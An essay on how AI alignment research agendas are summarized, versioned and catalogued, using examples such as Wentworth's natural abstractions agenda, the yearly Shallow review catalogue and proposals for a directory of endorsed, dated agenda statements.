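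The summary of natural abstractions is also partly out of date. *Natural Latents* (2025), a later paper on the agenda, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for guaranteeing that agents with different ways of describing the world can translate between their concepts. Roughly, a concept has to account for all the information that different parts of the world carry about each other, and it has to be recoverable from each part. Someone who read only the 2023 summary would think this part of the theory was still a rough sketch. However, the new result guarantees only that translation is possible in principle. The agents still have to work out which words refer to which concepts, so the 2023 complaint about how minds store information may still partly apply.

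Narrower summaries last longer. After Yudkowsky's correction, Shah was summarizing what Yudkowsky had argued in one conversation. That conversation won't change, so the summary can't go out of date even if Yudkowsky changes his mind. But someone has to keep writing new summaries. The latest episode listed for Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* is from July 2022, and readers who had relied on him to keep up with an agenda had to find another source.

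### Readers who stop at the summary

One reader of the 2023 summary wrote that they kept going back to it to explain Wentworth's hypothesis, because they finally had a single post that made people understand it. Lang, Chan and Jenner wanted this, but it also means some people know the agenda only in a form that Wentworth didn't write. The three had warned that they explained things in the way that made most sense to them, which might differ from how Wentworth would put it. The risk of misrepresentation seems small here, because Jenner later said that Wentworth seemed mostly on board with the list of claims.

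Errors accumulate when people summarize summaries. Shah's planned newsletter item about Nguyen's document would have given subscribers Shah's account of Nguyen's account of Christiano. If each summarizer gets 90% of the claims right and nobody fixes earlier mistakes, 81% are right after two rounds. Shah could probably have caught some of Nguyen's mistakes, because he had given Nguyen feedback and knew Christiano's work, but a newcomer writing a third account from the newsletter alone couldn't have.

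Readers of an accurate summary can also miss its authors' main conclusion. In a later review, Jenner was proud of the list of claims and stood by the criticisms, but was less sure that the work had been useful. Many junior researchers had seemed excited about the agenda, and an important reason for writing was Jenner's sense that some of them had too rosy a picture of it. Jenner still found Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic" than Jenner's own views, and regretted not making this clearer.

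By then, Jenner had the impression that people were discussing natural abstractions much less, but allowed that this could be wrong. Jenner thought this might be because Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentoring junior researchers in a training programme, because newer research directions had attracted attention, or because many people had quietly become more pessimistic about the agenda. Jenner still thought that very careful summaries could be worth the effort, but would now focus on getting a few important points across rather than trying to cover everything.

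## Do living documents and versioned statements keep an agenda's claims current?

An agenda can change after someone summarizes it. Its proponents usually know about the change first, so they are better placed than summarizers to keep a statement of it current. They can revise a single text in place (a living document) or publish numbered or dated editions and leave the old ones up (a versioned statement).

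The difference matters most once somebody has criticized the text. Suppose an agenda says in January that people will check every step of an AI's reasoning. In March a critic argues that there are far too many steps. The proponents agree, and in April they decide to have people check a random sample instead. If they edit the text in place, new readers see the current claim. But someone who follows the critic's link in May will find nothing about checking every step, and may conclude that the critic made it up. If the proponents publish a second edition instead, the criticized text remains available, but readers who follow the critic's link to the first edition may never learn that there is a second.

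Proponents can keep a statement both current and citable with a few web pages. One address always shows the latest edition, each edition also keeps its own address, and a changelog lists what changed and why. The April entry could read: "Dropped the claim that people check every step. They now check a random sample, because of the objection published in March." The critic can still link to the January edition, which made the original claim, and readers can see that the objection led to the change.

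An automatic edit history is a poor substitute for a changelog. It records which words changed, but a reader has to guess whether the author changed their mind or just fixed a clumsy sentence. It can also fill up with events other than edits. In an April 2025 copy of the Alignment Forum's *Research Agendas* page, the visible history lists only posts that people had attached to the page. LessWrong's version of the page is marked as last edited in September 2021.

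Even small edits can remove something a critic relied on. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), the first edition of a yearly catalogue, originally said of one kind of research on neural networks that it was "unclear if this is being pushed much anymore". Someone who had done such work objected in the comments. The entry now says "alive and well" and links to recent papers. The correction was right, but later readers can understand the objection only because it quotes the original wording.

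Saved copies can show how a page has changed. In one copy of a comment section, a reader asks for an expert to make a public reading list on AI control, which is research on getting useful work safely out of AIs that may be misaligned. In another copy, presumably a later one, the same comment no longer makes the request and instead links to a sequence of posts on that agenda. The newer comment is more useful to almost everyone, but only someone with both copies can see that the reader had to ask for a reading list.

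### Four agendas with more than one edition

LessWrong's index of research agendas lists several that their proponents have restated over the years. The old posts stay up beside the new ones:

| Proponent | Statements | How they relate |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | "v0.9", 17 June 2019; an "ultra-simplified" agenda, 22 November 2019 | The index has no version 1 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | First statement, 4 July 2018; "Status 2023", 19 April 2023 | The second reports on the same agenda nearly five years later |
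| John Wentworth | *The Plan*, 10 December 2021; 2023 version, 29 December 2023; a 2025 update | The 2025 update sends readers to the 2023 version for the arguments |
| Steven Byrnes | Agenda update, 6 August 2021; "2022 review, '23 plans", 14 December 2022; "2024 review, '25 plans" | The later posts review one year and plan the next |

Armstrong's v0.9 is about combining a person's preferences into a utility function, a single score that an AI could maximize. A number just below 1 suggests that a finished version is coming. By 2022 Armstrong was working on concept extrapolation, which Soares had trouble describing. A reader can't tell from the version number whether Armstrong finished the earlier agenda, replaced it or lost interest, so a draft also needs a note on what became of it.

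Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AIs and defines what it means for one agent to be aligned with another. In 2022, the only full statement of her agenda in the index was from 2018. The index now also includes a 2023 report, but LessWrong lists the 2018 statement first and the report 17 places lower, with no note connecting them. A newcomer who starts at the top could spend about half an hour, by the site's estimate, reading the 2018 statement without realizing that there is a newer one.

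Wentworth restates his plan often enough that a recent version is usually available, but individual claims can still prove wrong between editions. His 2022 plan mentioned a proof that he later told Lang, Chan and Jenner was mistaken. It makes sense to leave the 2022 text unchanged, because it records what he believed at the time. But an old edition like that needs a dated note beside the mistaken claim, or readers will keep citing the proof.

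Byrnes studies how the brain's inborn circuitry produces social and moral instincts, hoping to adapt some of them for AI. His yearly reviews also contain plans, so a reader can compare what he intended to do with what happened. The reviews have also helped with other people's accounts of the agenda. When *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* left it out, Byrnes commented with a link to his latest update. The editors were able to restore the entry quickly because a current statement already existed.

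### One entry in three editions

Readers can also follow one account of an agenda through three editions of the yearly catalogue. The largest agenda it covers is what most AI companies do by default, which is to train a model, look at its outputs, and adjust it until the outputs improve. The editors wrote this entry themselves, so the changes are in their account and not necessarily in proponents' views.

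| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Prosaic alignment, or alignment by default | Iterative alignment | Iterative alignment, with separate parts for work during and after pretraining |
| Label on the assumptions | "Imputed assumptions" | "Theory of change (imputed)" | "General theory of change" |
| Added | | Training for what people want also prevents what they don't want | Language models don't seem very dangerous and might scale to AGI |
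| Dropped | | The argument that people can notice some kinds of over-optimization and correct them | The word "imputed" |
| Estimated staff | About 1,000 | More than 1,000 | More than 500 |

The editors replaced the name "prosaic alignment" because they thought people should generally name things in ways that those covered would endorse, and those covered would not endorse this one. They added in a footnote that Christiano's original post was about aligning "prosaic AGI", not about a prosaic way of aligning AGI.

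The loss of "imputed" matters more to critics than the new name does, because readers could see from it that the editors had worked out the assumptions themselves. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the list has no such label and is in quotation marks, so it looks like something a proponent said. A critic could easily quote it as the companies' own position.

The 2025 edition's section on changes explains that the main division is now between "black-box" and "white-box" research, roughly whether researchers study a model's behaviour or look inside it. It also lists new sections and says that the editors no longer collect funding figures. But it describes changes to the catalogue's organization, not to the claims within an entry. The staff estimate fell by about half, and a reader can't tell whether people left or the editors counted differently. A changelog for an agenda would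 have to record changes to individual claims.

### What two hours per agenda can buy

The 2023 editors started the catalogue because they thought the field had almost no shared knowledge of what people were doing, what they had abandoned, and what they had renamed. One of them wrote that the active agendas had changed completely in five years unless you described them very vaguely. The catalogue has since grown from about 200 links to about 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The editors spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025.

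According to the 2025 edition's *Methodology* page, the editors collected more than 3,000 candidate links, using software and language models to help with the first sorting, and divided about 70 agendas among the team. They sent a draft of about 80 pages to 10 friends in AI safety, then asked 50 technical researchers for a quick review of the parts they knew best.

At two hours each, 70 entries take about 140 hours. Someone who commented on the 2023 edition had written up an opinion of another person's agenda about three times, and each had taken something like 100 hours just to state the disagreement clearly. At that rate, 70 agendas would take 7,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. Two hours is enough to find the recent papers and the people to ask, which is most of what the editors promise, but not enough to find out whether an agenda's assumptions fit together.

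Quick reviews by researchers don't make the entries endorsed statements either. The 2025 editors thank more than 30 people, including Wentworth, Kosoy and Byrnes, but don't say which passages each person read or whether they agreed with them. Chi Nguyen's account of iterated amplification, which includes Christiano's comments, was much clearer on both points.

The catalogue can also miss the best statement of an agenda because it is organized by year. The 2025 entry on natural abstractions lists eight works, including *Natural Latents*, but none of Wentworth's plans. With a few exceptions, that year's catalogue covered work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. The 2023 version of the plan was too old to count as output, even though Wentworth still sends readers to it for the argument. A separate line in each entry for the agenda's main statement, whatever its age, would solve this.

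One proponent supplied such a link. Chris Lakin, who had written about using the boundaries between agents and their surroundings to make AI safe, told the 2024 editors that they had linked to "a very old post" and named the one that "should be the canonical link". Lakin needed only one sentence to correct the link, but an outsider comparing the two posts might have picked the wrong one.

### Errors that survive a new edition

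A new edition can repeat old mistakes. The 2023 catalogue listed a comment by Soares as a critique of Open Agency Architecture, a plan for using AI with formal safety guarantees. A reader pointed out that Soares had described the comment as an attempt to "regurgitate the idea". The 2024 edition linked to the same comment as a critique of guaranteed safe AI, a closely related agenda, and the reader pasted the same complaint again.

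Other mistakes were new. A member of Kosoy's project corrected the 2023 estimate of three to six full-time employees to about two, plus another major contributor. In 2025, someone from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, reported that all three papers listed for the company had invented titles, although the links led to real work. The entry also listed a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a placeholder instead of a link. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible. The editors had said they limited such models to one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, and dozens of people had seen drafts.

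Corrections go out of date too. A researcher told the 2023 editors that they had credited him with a $68,000 grant when he had received nothing. He later reported that the funder had written to say he would get a grant after all, though the amount might change. Both comments were accurate when he wrote them. A catalogue that copied the first without its date would have corrected the $68,000 figure but wrongly implied that he was still getting no grant.

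One commenter expected the clarity of the 2023 edition to be rare, partly because updating it takes a lot of work and partly because it was "now subject to optimization pressure". Researchers whose funders read a catalogue have a reason to make their entries look good. Editors should still ask them, because in the AE Studio case the people who did the work noticed a mistake that other reviewers had missed. Editors can reduce the risk of flattering entries by marking which parts came from proponents.

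### Silent, renamed or dead

The catalogue is especially useful for checking whether anyone still works on an agenda. It has one list of agendas and organizations with no public output that year and another, called the "Graveyard", of those the editors know to be inactive. In 2025 the editors seem to have checked most of these cases with people involved, in case they had missed something.

The separation matters because silence can have several causes. Conjecture is on the 2025 list of active organizations with no public output that the editors knew of. MIRI's agent foundations work, which includes HRAD, was already in the Graveyard in 2024, with a note that some of the people continue to work on alignment elsewhere. A critic of HRAD should know this before asking MIRI to defend its 2014 agenda, although the arguments may still matter to the people who continue to work on alignment.

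OpenAI's Superalignment team, which tried to build an AI alignment researcher, shows how hard it can be to tell what has ended. The 2024 Graveyard listed only the name "OpenAI Superalignment Team", and a reader asked whether the team had gone too. One of the people responsible for the catalogue answered that some of the staff and work seemed to continue under OpenAI Alignment Science. The reader replied that the press had described the team as fully dissolved, with its leaders gone. They eventually agreed that the agenda was still alive, at least elsewhere in the field. Anyone announcing that an agenda has ended should therefore specify whether they mean the name, the team or the research.

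### The proposal for a directory

A commenter on the 2023 catalogue suggested turning it into a community wiki, so that the people it covered could provide "endorsed representations of their own work". The difficulty was deciding who could add an entry. The same commenter suggested letting researchers describe their work in comments, for others to vote up or down according to whether the research seemed legitimate.

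Another commenter's more detailed plan was for researchers to each write an agenda of one to five pages, which somebody would collect and advertise. The collection could be one enormous Google Doc, with maintainers who approved nearly all of the researchers' suggestions about their own topics. Or it could be a directory of separate documents, each with a researcher responsible for keeping it current. A maintainer would occasionally remind people to update their documents, and reassign a topic if necessary.

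The directory is the better of the two designs. It gives each statement an owner with the standing to endorse it, and allows for a new owner if the first stops replying. Reassignment raises the problem of authority again, because a new owner can maintain the text without being able to say what the originator believes. The directory should therefore show when ownership changed. It should also save old editions, since a Google Doc can change at any time and outsiders may not be able to see its history.

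Nobody seems to have built the directory as proposed. The person who suggested it was willing to help, and might have tried it alone, but wouldn't take responsibility for making it happen. Someone replied that ai-plans.com already did this. That site aimed to collect research agendas and let people comment on their strengths and vulnerabilities, and it held regular events for writing critiques, with Soares among the judges. It was a promising way to get criticism, but the person replying didn't say that each agenda's proponent would keep a short statement up to date, which was the directory's main purpose.

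LessWrong had much of the necessary software. Someone who apparently worked on the site pointed out that people could already create and edit tag pages with histories and comment sections. The site's team had also considered adding general wiki pages, but it wasn't clear how to get people to notice them.

A year later, a commenter on the 2024 edition asked how to make it more of a "living document" and suggested a public GitHub repository where researchers could propose changes to their own entries and everyone could see the history. The 2025 editors published a website, a spreadsheet and a repository with their data and code, but they still wrote the entries centrally, once a year. A team member said in the comments that they were thinking of making the catalogue "real-time rather than annual".

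If the catalogue changed continuously, its editors could fix errors sooner, but readers might lose the kind of three-edition comparison that showed the word "imputed" disappearing. The editors could avoid this by saving a dated copy every few months.

### Abandoned documents

Neel Nanda's *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape* is a Google Doc that explains several agendas, including iterated amplification. Its status line reads "Partially published, the rest abandoned, extremely out of date". Nanda had spent about 20 hours on it and shown it to about 20 people. It still contains a note to insert a list of names and a request for alternative first sentences.

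Parts of the document were written at different times. A disclaimer near the top describes Nanda as an intern at DeepMind, but a later note about conflicts of interest says he recently started working on interpretability under Chris Olah and mentions colleagues at Anthropic. Neither passage has a date. A reader can spot this inconsistency because it concerns Nanda's job, but a similar mismatch between two technical claims could easily go unnoticed.

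The status line is much better than nothing, but it applies to the whole document. Nanda's explanation of the basic amplification cycle may still be a good introduction to Christiano's 2018 scheme, while his list of what researchers are working on has probably aged much worse. A notice could identify which parts are still reliable, when the author last checked them, and where to go instead. Nanda's sharing guidelines are "Do whatever you want", so anyone can copy the document and update it.

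Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, handled the end of a project more clearly. In June 2017 she published *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* on LessWrong. MIRI had planned to pursue AAMLS, which dealt with advanced machine learning systems, as its second agenda alongside agent foundations. Readers can learn who stopped and when from the title and date alone. By writing "currently", Taylor also avoided claiming that the agenda was dead.

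Abandonment is hard to flag, because the person who stops caring about an agenda is usually the one who would have to write the notice. An author can write the notice in advance by including an expiry date, such as "If nobody has confirmed this by June 2027, treat it as historical". Readers will then see the warning even if the author has changed jobs and forgotten about the statement.

### The least a statement needs

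A useful statement can be short. Wentworth's agenda makes a good example because the 2023 summary by Lang, Chan and Jenner reported so much about what he considered proved, doubtful or missing. A statement from that spring might have looked like this:

| Part | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Date | Spring 2023. Replaces the 2022 plan. |
| Endorsers | John Wentworth, for every claim below. |
| Claims and their status | Information passed along a chain eventually levels off: proved. What survives is small enough to be a useful concept: not proved. |
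| Known gaps | The theory measures how much information two minds share, but not how they store it. |
| What would change the author's mind | Only Wentworth could fill this in. |
| Changes since the last edition | The 2022 plan mentions a proof that was wrong. The statement it was meant to prove is probably false (80%). |

A statement's title should include its date if possible, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does. That document lists priorities for the whole field rather than setting out a single agenda, but the habit is worth copying. The 2025 catalogue calls an earlier edition just "The Singapore Consensus", which could now mean either one. Readers who cite a statement should also name the edition. The 2024 catalogue lists Conjecture's *The Compendium* among the field's manifestos by title alone, so a later reader can't tell which wording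 the editors saw.

People who endorse an agenda should say which of its claims they accept. If three people work on an agenda for different reasons, each can sign the claims they rely on. HRAD would have been much easier to criticize if Soares and Demski had each marked which arguments for it they accepted.

Proponents can label the status of each claim with a single word, such as "proved", "tested", "conjecture" or "hunch". These labels let them include ideas that aren't ready for a precise statement. Critics can still attack a hunch, but they know that refuting one wording of it may not refute the underlying idea.

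The line on what would change the author's mind is the hardest to write. ARC's bet about estimating how networks behave is a good example to follow. Some proponents won't be able to name a test like that, but they can at least name the assumption whose failure would worry them most, as Christiano did in his reply to Yudkowsky.

If the first edition takes 20 hours, as Nanda's overview did, and each yearly revision takes five, the total over five years is 20 + 4 × 5 = 40 hours, less than half the time the commenter spent on a single critique. The proponent still has to do the work, but catalogue editors could help, since they already write to dozens of researchers every year. They could ask each one for these six items, publish the answers as the researcher's own words, and print "no reply" where there wasn't one.

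None of these cases shows that critics argue better once they have such a statement. Researchers could collect critiques from before and after a statement appears and count how often proponents reply that the critic has misunderstood them. One agenda wouldn't be enough, because the critics and topics would also change. Researchers could get better evidence by giving some critics the short statement and others the existing posts, then asking the proponent to mark misreadings without knowing which critic had read what.

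Some agendas have nobody who could write a canonical statement. The 2025 editors call Anthropic's research on circuits inside neural networks very coherent, but they call iterative alignment "leaderless". Hundreds of people work on iterative alignment, and many of them may not think of themselves as having an agenda. A company can state why it expects the method to work on its own models, but no one can speak for the whole field.

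Requiring a statement can also hide early research. The 2024 catalogue excluded exploratory work without "a manifesto", and the 2025 editors tried to include such work but said they mostly failed. To be included, someone with a promising idea but no list of claims would have to invent claims and then defend them. For such work, a dated paragraph with the researcher's name, their research question and the words "no claims yet" would be more accurate.
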